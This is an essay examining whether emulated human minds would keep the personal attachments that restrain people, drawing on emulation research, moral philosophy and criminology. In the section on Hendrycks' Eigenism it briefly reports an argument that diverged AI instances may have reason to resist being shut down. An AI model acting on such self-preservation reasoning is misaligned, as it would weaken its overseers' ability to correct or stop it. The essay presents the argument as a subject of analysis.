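# Whether an emulated mind would keep the attachments that restrain a person

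## Emulated minds and the argument about their attachments

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists, neuroscientists and computer scientists write about them, partly because an emulated person would start with the memories, habits and loyalties of someone who already exists, and partly because that person would live under conditions no human has known. Love for a child or a close friend gives a person reasons to hold back from ruthless acts. It is unclear whether those reasons would survive in an emulation that runs a hundred times faster than its family, exists in a thousand copies, or never hears from home again.

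The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), gave an early account of how emulating a mind might work. Researchers would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes when its neighbours act on it. They would then take apart the brain of one person, called the original, record each unit's state and connections, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works, and the researchers would likewise need no theory of memory or affection.

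Once a mind is a running program whose state operators can read and write, they can do things to it that nobody can do to a living person. They can pause it and resume it a year later without the mind experiencing a gap. They can send its state to another city and run it there. They can also load the state onto a second machine while the first keeps running. There are then two people, each a copy, who are identical at that moment and diverge as their experiences differ.

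Faster hardware runs the same computation in less time. The speed-up factor, k, is the number of hours an emulation experiences in one hour of calendar time. In Hanson's worked example, k is about 260, the rate at which he estimated a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall could move. At that rate, an emulation lives through about five years of subjective time in a calendar week.

### Where the research stands

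*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for models that produce the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary would not qualify, though it could imitate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A model trained on a man's letters might likewise imitate his attachment to his wife by writing to her tenderly, yet contain nothing that would stop it from harming her.

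By this standard, no one has completely emulated an animal yet, though work on the fruit fly is well advanced. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a full wiring diagram, or connectome, of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Six months earlier, the company Eon Systems had connected a model of a fly's brain, built from an older connectome, to a simulated body that walked towards food, cleaned its antennae and ate. The company listed the system's limits in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model steers through a small number of neurons, but the legs are moved by controllers trained separately to imitate walking flies, and what the simulated fly sees has little effect on what it does.

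The underlying brain model is simple. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that the model's builders took from the map only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share, and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. When they tested the model's predictions by activating the cells in question in living flies, some of the predictions were correct and others were wrong. After hobbyists connected the newer map to video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

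Larger brains are much further off. The biggest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) describes a supercomputer model of an entire mouse cortex, but the model cannot have the wiring of one actual animal because so little of any mouse brain has been mapped at the level of synapses. The largest comparable human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons, and a whole human brain has 86 billion.

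The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) estimates that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away and that a human one is "likely a few decades away". In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, also expects a human emulation to take decades. The two forecasts are hardly independent, since the Allen Institute's article is largely an account of the same report. Januszewski and Jain, at Google, give no date and say that modelling the human brain is out of reach for now.

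### What a copied mind would bring along

Part of the interest in emulation comes from the hope that it would preserve human values. Nobody has managed to write down everything a decent person cares about in a form a machine could follow. A decent person's brain already holds all of it, so a faithful emulation would too, without anyone having to specify it. Schons writes that he came to the subject for roughly this reason, hoping that AI built from human thought and behaviour would act more in line with human values. He is now less sure, given how fast AI is developing. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) examines a related hope, that emulations could supply more trusted human thinking during a critical period.

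An obvious objection is that emulation would copy a person's other traits along with their attachments. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point out that humans wage war, judge with systematic bias and often fail to cooperate with outsiders, and that a naive replica of the human brain would reproduce these traits along with the good ones. They argue that emulating an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would not settle the matter and would only raise further questions about identity and values.

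In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) take a harsher view of people, arguing that they are "anything but safe" even though they already have human values. They say that law, religion, punishment, family and love have failed to make people safe over thousands of years, and that people lie, steal and kill "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with".

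If that last claim is even roughly right, a person's good record would be partly the result of their circumstances, which a scan doesn't copy. That weakens the hope more than the list of human vices does. The hope still has some support. Mineault and colleagues themselves see an advantage in human-like intelligence because people have experience of dealing with it, and a known individual is surely easier to predict than a mind designed from scratch. But all of that experience is of people who have one body, live at the same speed as their neighbours and have to answer to their families.

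### The argument in four steps

The worry about attachments accepts the hopeful premise, that the emulation really does begin as the person it copies, and asks what happens next.

1. Partial attachments restrain the people who have them. A partial attachment is a lasting special concern for particular people, such as a child or a friend, beyond what one feels for strangers.
2. A faithful emulation starts with the attachments of its original.
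3. Speed-up, copying and separation weaken those attachments.
4. What remains is freer than the original and more dangerous.

An example from Hanson illustrates the third step, though he was writing about wages. He imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied, and assumes for simplicity that the original keeps her painting, spouse and job while the copy starts from scratch. The copy would remember the marriage just as clearly as the original does.

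The fourth step is a conclusion, but it does not follow from the first three steps alone. One unstated assumption is that nothing else, such as conscience, fear of punishment or new ties, would restrain the emulated mind instead. Another is that the attachments prevented more harm than they caused, which is far from obvious. Mineault and colleagues count the preference for family and for one's own group among human failings, and this preference is close to what the first step treats as a restraint. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list family and love among the remedies that did not work. Neither point refutes the first step, since a restraint that sometimes fails is still a restraint, but together they show that the step needs its own argument.

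The conclusion is also comparative, namely that the emulation would be less held back than the original was. Separate support would be needed for the much stronger claim that the emulation would become a maximizer, an agent that pursues one open-ended goal as far as it can and gives independent weight to nothing else.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker briefly state a similar fear in the same 2016 paper, saying that digital uploads of human minds concern them as much as AI does. They reason that an emulation without a body would not feel hunger, thirst or tiredness, and so would not want what humans want, because physiological needs largely define people. Someone free of human weaknesses, or of humanity's limited intelligence, "may lose all allegiances to humanity", they argue, because that person would no longer be part of it.

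The remark differs from the four-step argument in two ways. It concerns humanity at large, and a man might stop caring about the species while still loving his sister. The cause is also different. Yampolskiy's emulation drifts away because it has lost its needs and become more capable, however much contact it keeps with home. Part of the reasoning also rests on the paper's definition of humanity as unaltered humans. That definition does exclude an emulation, but people can care about those outside their group, as they do about their dogs.

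The closest the paper comes to evidence is a comparison with religion. Some people raised to make serving God their highest goal later reason their way out of it, which the paper cites as a sign that intelligent agents can shed loyalties others instilled in them. But many people keep their faith for life, and those who lose it often do so because they stop believing certain factual claims about the world. Love for a daughter does not rest on a disputed fact in the same way, so the comparison is doubtful evidence about her father's emulation.

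### Whether the attachments survive the scan

The lack of a body does bear directly on the second step. In 1994 Hanson wrote of "proto-uploads", brain models that are not quite good enough because they get important details wrong, such as the hormonal regulation of emotions. He expected most of them to go mad or attempt suicide. If such an error affected attachments, they would be missing or damaged before anyone sped the emulation up or copied it.

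Today's models show how easily this could happen. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole populations of neurons respond, and that existing sensors can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of signals involved. Mineault adds that a connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not the exact strength or delay of each contact. Eon Systems says that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are "largely missing" from the virtual fly, although a living fly responds differently to the same stimulus depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or ready to lay eggs.

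Flies are a poor guide to human love, so the comparison supports only the general point that body chemistry alters what a given circuit does. That point might also apply to people. Suppose a man's memories of his daughter lie mostly in his brain's wiring, but how strongly they move him depends on chemistry that a wiring diagram leaves out. A model with the wiring alone would recognise her and remember her birthday but feel very little. No experiment has tested whether human attachment divides up this way.

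Hanson's prediction is reassuring in one respect, because people would notice an emulation that went mad. An emulation that functioned well and lacked only warmth would be more worrying. Zanichelli and colleagues describe testing a model against recorded brain activity and against the original's behaviour, and say the field has no standard criteria for either test. Hanson expected early emulations to earn money through work such as mathematics and writing novels. A buyer who checked only the mathematics would have no reason to look for missing affection, though the original's family might notice it within minutes if asked.

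All of this would be a defect in the copying, which better engineering could in principle remove. The scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate models includes interacting neuromodulator systems, with feedback, at its emulation end, and their account of embodiment includes feeding body-wide signals such as hormones into the model. A program without these would be a poor emulation, or not an emulation at all. The third step is harder to fix with engineering. Mineault and colleagues note that a replica can go wrong because its makers captured the physical details incorrectly or because it receives different inputs, much as identical twins can end up with very different lives. A perfect scan removes only the first cause. The rest of this discussion therefore assumes that the copy is faithful, hormones and bodily signals included, and that on its first day the emulation loves everyone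 the original loved.

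## How personal attachments restrain people

The claim that partial attachments restrain people is easier to test on an ordinary case than on an emulation. Suppose a woman manages the pension savings of ten thousand people and finds a way to divert some of the money. It would pay for her son's education and a bigger house, and she thinks she is unlikely to be caught, but she decides against it. Love for her son and husband may partly explain her decision, but an attachment has several parts, and each could restrain her in a different way.

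### The parts of an attachment

We can divide personal attachment into four parts: the capacity to bond, concern for a particular person, the ongoing relationship, and accountability to others. This division is meant for the question about emulations, and none of the philosophers and criminologists discussed below uses it.

The woman's capacity to bond is her general tendency to become attached to people. It has made her fond of several colleagues, and she dislikes the thought of deceiving them for years. It also matters for friends she has not made yet, since she would have to hide the theft from all of them too.

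She cares about a particular person, her son, for his own sake. She pictures him visiting her in prison, or finding out at thirty that stolen money paid for his degree. These thoughts would matter to her even if he had moved abroad and stopped writing.

The ongoing relationship is the shared history, contact and mutual recognition between her and her son. He asks about her work at supper. If she went ahead, she would have to lie to him, and he would trust her because of things that were no longer true.

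Accountability to others means that people close to her can notice what she does, object to it, and withdraw something she values. Her husband reads the bank statements, so he could ask where the money came from, and he could leave. This would deter her somewhat even if she no longer loved him, as long as she still valued the home they share.

In ordinary life, caring about someone, having a relationship with them, following their wishes and being accountable to them don't always occur together. A father who has not spoken to his daughter for ten years may still care about her, although the relationship has ended. A widow may act as her husband would have wished, but he can no longer object if she doesn't. A clerk whose supervisor checks the books is accountable to someone he may not like.

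The woman in the example wants the money largely for her son, so her concern for him gives her a motive for the fraud as well as a reason against it. Which is stronger depends on what she thinks would be good for him and how likely she thinks she is to be caught. Her husband may also fail to hold her accountable if he would rather have the house than know where the money came from.

### Williams and Wolf on single-mindedness

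The best-known philosophical defence of personal commitments is "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), an essay by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams describes a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend his choice by saying that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, the essay suggests that she might have hoped he was moved only by the thought that she was his wife, without the further thought that saving her was permissible, which Williams calls "one thought too many".

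If Williams is right, love restrains people directly. The pension manager doesn't consult a principle to decide whether she may ruin her son's life, so a clever argument against the principle wouldn't change her mind. Williams thought that commitments of this kind give people their reason for going on living, and he called the deepest of them ground projects. The chapter *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains that a ground project need not be selfish and may demand self-sacrifice, but may also conflict radically with morality.

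Williams illustrates such a conflict with a fictionalised Gauguin, whose deepest commitment, to painting, leads him to reject his obligations to his wife and children. Williams therefore gives good reason to think that personal commitments are powerful, but he does not claim that they usually prevent harm.

Susan Wolf's *Moral Saints* (1982) comes closer to the worry about maximizers. Wolf imagines a person whose every action is as morally good as possible and argues that nobody has much reason to want to be like that. She also explains how one value can take over a life. Someone who longs to be an Olympic swimmer gives up other pleasures because swimming matters more to her, but she still wants those pleasures, so giving them up is a sacrifice. In Wolf's view, the desire to be as good as possible instead "subsumes or demotes" the person's other desires. She sees something similar in the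 pure aesthete, in a certain kind of religious ideal, and in the thoroughgoing egoist, and says that people naturally describe such ideals as fanatical.

Wolf also considers a utilitarian, someone who aims at the greatest total wellbeing and counts everyone's equally. He might allow himself some private interests because they keep him useful, as long as he is willing to drop them when they stop serving the general good. Wolf replies that only weak and rather peculiar passions can survive under that condition. Similarly, a love or friendship he held on those terms could not restrain him from pursuing his main goal, because he would give it up as soon as the two conflicted.

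However, the moral saint Wolf describes is patient, hospitable and reluctant to think badly of anyone, and she objects that he would be dull and lack an identifiable self. She grants that Mother Teresa was morally better than the people she would rather take as models. Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that real saints are not bland, citing St Francis's eccentricity and Gandhi's habit of telling the truth when it offended people. Neither Wolf nor Adams describes a ruthless person. Wolf makes it plausible that independent attachments keep a single goal from taking over, but whether that prevents harm depends on the goal.

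### Care weighted by connectedness

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that a benevolent goal can be dangerous too. It criticizes the impartial form of utilitarianism. If AIs could experience far more happiness per unit of electricity than people can, total wellbeing would be highest in a world that gave AIs nearly everything. The commentary warns that utilitarians at AI companies might therefore accept a risk of human extinction.

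The evidence about actual people is thin. AI Frontiers cites one researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would be comfortable with replacement by morally superior AIs. It also concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it has in mind would endorse extinction. The danger it describes lies in what the theory implies people should do, and people often don't do everything their theories imply they should, sometimes because of their attachments.

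As an alternative, the commentary proposes Eigenism, which comes from Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He proposes that a rational agent should maximise the sum

S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

where i runs over everyone who has wellbeing, wᵢ is how well that individual is doing, and cᵢ is how connected that individual is to the agent. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian uses the same c for all. Eigenism lies between them and gives a spouse more weight than a colleague and a colleague more than a stranger. A parent who saves her own child from a burning building instead of two strangers is, on this account, acting rationally.

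Hendrycks measures connectedness by information. A person's identity is a pattern of memories, values, relationships and traits, and other people carry parts of it. When the pieces of the pattern are independent of each other, the rule is

cᵢ = (1/H) × Σ h(X)/n(X)

where H is the total information in the pattern, h(X) is the information in one piece X that individual i carries, and n(X) is the number of individuals who carry that piece. All the carriers of a piece thus share the credit for it equally. A memory that only two people have counts for much more than a language that millions speak.

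Hendrycks considers an AI that starts a thousand identical instances of itself, 999 of which its operators later shut down. Hendrycks compares the loss to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*, since the play would be destroyed only if the last copy were shredded too. But as the instances have different experiences, each acquires a pattern of its own, and deleting one becomes a real loss that the instance may have reason to resist.

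When the rule is applied to a married man's emulation, it also affects his wife. Suppose only she and the emulation have a certain memory, so each gets half the credit for it. If an operator then makes 999 copies of the emulation, 1,001 individuals carry the memory, and her credit falls to about a thousandth. She still counts as much as any one copy with respect to that memory, but the emulation and its copies together outweigh her a thousand to one. A man who followed the formula would have reason to care less about his wife, compared with everyone who shares his memories, simply because someone had copied him.

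The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* raises a related objection that, under the sharing rule, creating many more copies of a suffering person is almost harmless if a vast number are already suffering. It also objects that people should help their wives and children for those people's own sake, whereas Eigenism makes the reason depend on how much of oneself they carry. By that reasoning, a parent should save a stranger's child over her own if the stranger's child happened to resemble her more. This is a serious problem for Eigenism as an account of love. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, for example, holds that the reason for love is the relationship itself.

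The weights matter more for restraint than the theory behind them. Hendrycks gives rough estimates for a typical person, which he calls illustrative: 0.577 for the self, 0.093 for a spouse, 0.085 for an only child, and 0.0000000000075 for a stranger from the same culture. Suppose the pension fraud would make the manager's son one unit better off and each of her ten thousand clients one unit worse off. With these weights, the son's gain counts more than a million times as much as the clients' combined loss, and her own gain would add to the case for stealing.

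Hendrycks does not endorse that sort of conduct. He says that people have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers directly than to help them, because everyone benefits from sustaining a society that condemns predation. Other people's indignation damages an offender's standing, and guilt lowers her wellbeing. But this means that love does very little to restrain the manager. She holds back because others would blame her and because she has absorbed their standards. If she were sure of escaping both blame and guilt, the weighted sum would mostly favor the fraud.

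Hendrycks also makes an argument about AI that resembles the claim under test. He writes that an AI with a long private history with particular people would protect them as part of its extended self, whereas an AI with equally shallow ties to everyone would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. He expects that many AIs, each bonded to different people, would resist any attack on humanity as a whole. Each AI would have strong reasons to protect only its own companions, so most of the protection for strangers would come from other AIs.

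### The utilitarian reply

Utilitarians answer that impartial people would still have good reasons to give special care to the people close to them. Chappell and Meissner (2023) point out in *The Special Obligations Objection* that most people need close bonds to stay healthy and motivated, so someone who tried to be impartial in every decision would probably do less good over a lifetime. Children also need adults who are devoted to them. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, they suggest that parental duties divide up a general duty to care for children. On this view, the duty to other people's children applies in full again when nobody is looking after them.

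According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of impartiality, Brad Hooker distinguishes three ways of being impartial: applying moral rules impartially, using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to decisions, and assessing the content of moral rules from an impartial standpoint. Chappell and Meissner take the third approach, assessing rules and practices impartially, and for that reason advise people not to make all their everyday decisions impartially.

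If a mother could save either her own child or five others, a utilitarian would say that she should save the five, but would also recommend the love that will lead her to save her own. The British philosopher Derek Parfit called such a choice blameless wrongdoing, because a good motive produces the wrong act. A utilitarian can therefore regard the mother's love as useful and still wish that it had restrained her less in this case.

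Chappell and Meissner also argue that partiality is self-defeating at the level of basic principle. In Parfit's Parent's Dilemma, two parents who cannot communicate must each choose between a small benefit for their own child and a larger one for the other's. Whatever the other parent chooses, each helps her own child more by choosing the small benefit, but if both do so, both children end up worse off than if both parents had chosen the larger one. Fraud is similar. A parent who cheats for her child's sake gains an advantage, but if all parents cheated, every child would grow up in a society where nobody's savings were safe.

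Chappell and Meissner add that a moderate defender of partiality must say how many strangers' lives outweigh the life of one's own child, and that any number looks arbitrary. Hendrycks's formula does give weights, and he estimates that all the strangers in the world together weigh about 0.007, a twelfth of the weight of an only child. Taken literally, and leaving aside indirect effects, these estimates have the alarming implication that a parent should let every stranger on Earth die to save an only child. Chappell and Meissner call such an absolute priority untenable, and that seems right.

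The utilitarian reply could give an emulation a reason for restraint without giving it a reason to keep its attachments. An impartial pension manager would refuse to rob her clients for her son's benefit, because their losses would count as much as his gains. That reason would hold even if she had no contact with anyone. But her attachments would be justified only by their effects, which would depend on her circumstances. Chappell and Meissner ask what would follow if people could become purely impartial without falling into depression, and answer that parental care would still matter to the children who receive it. If operators could edit an emulation's psychology to prevent depression, and its family no longer needed it, neither avoiding depression nor caring for its family would give it a reason to keep its attachments.

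### Marriage and crime

For decades, criminologists have studied how often attachments prevent wrongdoing, mostly in young men. In *Causes of Delinquency* (1969), the American sociologist Travis Hirschi asked why most people obey the law rather than why some break it. His answer, social bond theory, was that a bond to society restrains people and that delinquency is more likely when that bond is weak. He divided the bond into attachment to other people, commitment to a conventional life that one could lose, involvement in ordinary activities, and belief in the rules.

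Hirschi tested the theory with a survey of about 4,000 school pupils in the area of Richmond, California. Boys who were closer to their parents reported fewer offences. He argued that parents can restrain a child without being present, as long as the child thinks of them when tempted. An emulation might also be restrained by thinking of a parent or spouse, but most of Hirschi's pupils lived at home, so his survey cannot show how long the effect lasts without contact.

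A survey taken at one time cannot show whether closeness prevented trouble or trouble damaged closeness. Hirschi also thought that attachment to friends would restrain boys even when the friends were delinquent. Later research has mostly found the opposite, and having delinquent friends is one of the better predictors of delinquency. Whether an attachment restrains someone seems to depend largely on what the loved person approves of.

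Following the same people over time gives stronger evidence. Robert Sampson, John Laub and Christopher Wimer did this in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006), using criminal histories up to age 32 for 500 men whom earlier researchers had first studied as boys in Massachusetts reform schools. For 52 of the men, they also had interviews and records up to age 70.

Men who marry may already be less inclined to crime, so the researchers estimated how likely each man was to be married in each year, given his background and recent history. They gave more weight to the years in which his marital status was unexpected. If the estimates include everything relevant, this makes the married and unmarried years comparable, roughly as if marriage had been assigned at random. A man's odds of committing a crime were about 35 per cent lower when he was married than when he was unmarried. For a man with a 20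 per cent chance of offending in a given year while unmarried, that would mean a chance of about 14 per cent while married.

The study concluded that marriage inhibits crime, but it could not identify which part of marriage is responsible. A husband may commit fewer crimes because he loves his wife. She may also watch him, take up his evenings, and separate him from the friends he used to steal with. Laub and Sampson have stressed these other mechanisms in their work on the same men. Of the four parts, marriage combines concern, a relationship and accountability, and it also changes a man's routine.

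In a 2015 review, also called *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?*, Torbjørn Skardhamar and colleagues agreed that most studies find less crime among the married, but judged that the research had not shown marriage to be the cause. Weighting can correct only for what researchers have measured, so it can miss a private decision to settle down that leads a man both to stop stealing and to marry. The reviewers also noted that studies of the years around the wedding tended to find that offending had fallen before it.

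That timing is some evidence against the theory that marriage itself reduces crime, but weaker evidence against the theory that attachment does, since couples normally become attached before they marry. A decline before the wedding could reflect courtship, a change in attitude, or getting older. Close ties probably reduce crime somewhat in some men, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

The men in the 2006 study are also only loosely comparable to emulations. They had grown up poor in and around Boston in the first half of the twentieth century, and few had the opportunity to commit a large fraud. The study also compares married years with all unmarried years, including those before a man met his wife. An emulation would begin with a lifetime of close ties and then lose some of them, which differs from never having had them.

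### When attachments encourage wrongdoing

Other evidence suggests that ties between people can make them behave worse. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi tested this with dice in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015). One player rolled a die in private and reported a number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

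Honest players would match in about 17 per cent of rounds, but these pairs reported a match in about 82 per cent. That was 48 per cent more often than when people rolled and reported alone, and 96 per cent more often than when a lie benefited only the other player. Players cheated most when both gained from it. The first player could see that the partner's reports matched far too often to be honest, but had no financial reason to object because every match paid them both.

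The players had no close ties to each other, the sums were small, and only the experimenters lost money, so the experiment did not directly test the effects of love. It does show how accountability can fail when the people best placed to notice a wrong also profit from it. The pension manager's husband would be in that position if he wanted the bigger house.

Nepotism is a similar failure among people who do love each other. A mayor may give a city contract to his brother out of real affection. His relatives may also press him to do it, by treating him as disloyal if he chooses the better bidder. The philanthropist Zell Kravinsky, whom AI Frontiers quotes as an example of chilling impartiality, called commitment to the family "the rationalization for all manner of greed and selfishness". He exaggerates, but corrupt officials do often have families to provide for.

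Defenders of partiality make an exception for public office. Hendrycks says a public official should act for the community's shared pattern, so in that role the relevant connections are the community's, not the official's own. Otherwise the formula would imply that a mayor should favour his brother. Chappell and Meissner point out that the history of partiality includes discrimination by race, sex and religion, which should make people cautious about the forms they still accept. Attachment to one's own group can also turn into hostility to outsiders.

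### What the first step can support

The evidence suggests that an attachment gives people strong reasons not to harm those they are attached to, but protects strangers mainly when the loved ones would mind the harm, would find out about it, and could respond. This is a narrower claim than the one the argument starts from. For example, the manager's husband habitually reads bank statements, and that may protect her ten thousand clients more than her love for her son does.

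Personal attachments are one of several restraints that keep people from fraud, so someone who lost every close tie would lose only one of them. The manager may also refuse because she thinks stealing is wrong, or because an auditor visits every spring. Even taken at face value, the marriage research found only that marriage reduced offending, and many married men still committed crimes.

The effect of weaker attachments on an emulation therefore depends on which parts weaken. An emulation that stopped caring about its family would lose a reason to hold back, but also a motive for harming strangers on their behalf. If it still loved its daughter but nobody close to it could follow what it was doing, it would keep that motive and lose most of the restraint that having a daughter puts on how it treats other people.

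## Running faster than friends and family

If an emulation runs k times faster than its family, one week for them is k weeks for it. At k = 1,000, an emulation that has dinner with its family every Sunday would wait about 19 subjective years between dinners. If its wife took ten minutes to answer a message, it would wait what feels like about a week for her reply.

### How much contact remains

Suppose a 40-year-old structural engineer with an eight-year-old daughter has his brain scanned to create an emulation. The scan destroys his brain, so the emulation is the only father she has. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the first scans to be destructive in this way. The emulation works at high speed and slows to normal speed to see her.

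If he spends c hours a week with her and runs k times faster for the other 168 − c hours, he lives through c + k(168 − c) hours in that calendar week. The share of his life that he spends with her is

c / (c + k(168 − c))

With five hours of contact a week, this gives:

| Speed-up factor (k) | Subjective gap between weekly dinners | Subjective wait for a ten-minute reply | Share of life in contact |
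|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | 10 minutes | 3% |
| 10 | 10 weeks | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 17 hours | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 19 years | 1 week | 0.003% |

Longer visits help at low speeds. At k = 10, he could bring the share back to 3 per cent by spending 39 hours a week with her. At k = 1,000, he would need 163 hours, and she is awake for only about 112. Even if she gave him every waking hour and he ran fast only while she slept, time with her would make up 0.2 per cent of his life.

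Letters run into the same limit. If she wrote to him every evening, he would receive a letter every 2.7 subjective years. If he wrote back every subjective day, she would have a thousand letters to read by the next evening.

### How fast emulations would run

The size of k depends partly on economics. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson works it out from supply and demand. The brain is highly parallel and its cells signal slowly compared with electronics, so he expects hardware that runs a mind twice as fast to cost about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, the cost would rise faster than the speed. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that slowing an emulation down stops saving money once memory is the main expense, because the emulation needs about as much memory at half the speed.

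Between those limits, an hour of thought costs about the same at any speed, so k would depend mostly on the work. Hanson thinks running faster would be useful when firms are racing each other, when a negotiator could out-think a slower opponent, and when a single mind could do a job that would otherwise need constant coordination among several, such as writing a large software system. Emulations that often talk to each other would choose the same speed, so speeds would cluster. Those that often talk to ordinary humans would run at close to human speed.

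An emulated schoolteacher would therefore hardly have the problem, but the engineer would if his colleagues were also emulations. The problem might also take a while to appear. In his 1994 article, Hanson expected early emulations to gain little from speed, because most of their co-workers would be ordinary humans and most physical processes would run at a pace that suits humans. Faster speeds would make more economic sense once emulations worked mostly with one another.

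For that later period, Hanson puts the typical working speed at about 1,000 times human speed and expects neighbouring clusters to differ by a factor of about eight. At k = 8, an emulation experiences a weekly dinner as coming every eight weeks, which is roughly how often some parents who work abroad get home. At k = 512, two clusters further up, the dinner comes about every ten years. He expects the clusters to become social classes, with faster emulations having higher status. All of this assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The figure of 1,000 is a guess about such markets, and a government could keep k much lower by capping speeds.

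Emulations running at different speeds could still meet. Overcoming Bias describes the slower one moving temporarily to faster hardware, as junior managers would when they report to a fast boss. The engineer's daughter can't do that because her brain is biological, so her father has to slow down to her speed. If that means swapping hardware, it may cost him substantially each time.

### What sparse contact does to human ties

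The closest human comparison is with people who move apart but stay in touch. Roberts and Dunbar (2015), in *Managing Relationship Decay*, followed 25 pupils from a large English city for 18 months as they left school. Eleven went to universities elsewhere, eight to universities in the city, and six stayed there and worked. Between them they listed 1,291 relatives and friends, and rated how close they felt to each one from 1 to 10 at the start, after nine months, and at the end.

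Participants grew less close to their friends and closer to their relatives. The researchers also asked whom they would turn to in a crisis and whose death would devastate them. Of the relatives in this group at the start, 70 per cent were still in it at the end, compared with 49 per cent of the friends. Long-standing and close friendships held up no better than recent or casual ones.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *The costs of family and friends*, also reports on 25 students followed for 18 months, probably the same ones. It found that friendships suffered more than family ties when people were in touch less often or did fewer things together. Macmillan's *Intimacy*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, cites a study of 7,578 adults in seven countries, which found that living apart did not necessarily weaken ties between parents and their adult children.

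This is mildly encouraging for the engineer, whose daughter is family, but the separations were slight compared with an emulation's. In the school-leavers study, the average time since a participant had last been in touch with a friend rose from 28 days to 129, about the increase that k = 4 or 5 would produce. The participants were also children leaving their parents, and nobody has shown that a parent who leaves a young child would react in the same way. Since they were 18-year-olds, the study also provides no evidence about husbands and wives.

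The closeness scale also mixes the ongoing relationship with concern for the person. Its lowest point was "someone you never see or hear from", so a participant who loved an absent friend might have given a low rating just because they were out of touch. The question about whose death would be devastating comes nearer to measuring concern alone, but the researchers combined it with the one about whom to turn to for help.

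Work ties provide some evidence about why people lose touch. The American sociologist Ronald Burt studied "frequent and substantial business" ties among investment bankers over four years. According to Kleinbaum (2017), in *Reorganization and Tie Decay Choices*, Burt concluded that the things that help people form a tie also tend to slow its decay. Burt pointed out that circumstances often throw people together, and that it would be rude not to get on. Some later find that they don't enjoy each other's company or work well together, and they move on to people who suit them better. This is a plausible account of why colleagues lose touch, but few parents drop a daughter for that reason.

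Kleinbaum then studied a business school that assigned its students to classes at random and later reshuffled them at random, so that many lost an easy opportunity to meet. Losing touch was partly a choice, since students were more likely to keep up ties with people who were valuable to them, who also regarded them as friends, and with whom they shared other contacts.

The engineer's tie to his daughter is strong on two of these counts, because he values her and she loves him back. It is weak on the third, because he may meet hundreds of fast colleagues in the 19 years between dinners, and none of them knows her. So no one at work asks how she is doing at school or remarks that he hasn't mentioned her lately.

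### Whether time, missed contact or change does the damage

A tie might fade because time passes, because the two people are not in touch, or because one of them changes and finds new company. When an ordinary person moves away, all three happen together, and researchers have trouble separating their effects. For an emulation, one could happen without the others, so it matters which of them causes ties to fade.

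If attachments faded with time alone, the relevant time would be subjective. A faithful emulation runs every process in the brain k times faster, including whatever makes feelings fade. At k = 1,000, an emulated person's attachments would fade as much in a calendar month as in 83 years at normal speed, however often he wrote to his friends and family. They would not fade at all while he was paused.

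The human evidence is against this simple version. Roberts and Dunbar found that over 18 months, closeness to friends declined while closeness to relatives increased. People can also revive long-neglected ties. *The Reconnection Process*, a paper on business contacts, takes this as established and examines why some attempts to reconnect go well and others badly.

Missed contact does seem to matter. Young women in the school-leavers study stayed closer to old friends if they kept talking to them, and young men if they kept doing things together. If the same is true of an emulation, how it spends its five hours a week matters, and a father like the engineer might do better to build something with his daughter than to talk with her. But the emulation experiences 19 years for each of those weeks, and five hours in 19 years is far less contact than any of these students had with a friend they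 kept.

Students who had made many new friends by the ninth month also became less close to both their old friends and their relatives over the following nine months. Roberts and Dunbar explain this by the limited time anyone has for friendship. Students who moved away for university lost no more closeness to their old friends than those who studied in their home city, so distance itself made no difference. New surroundings cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who didn't go to university also grew less close to their friends.

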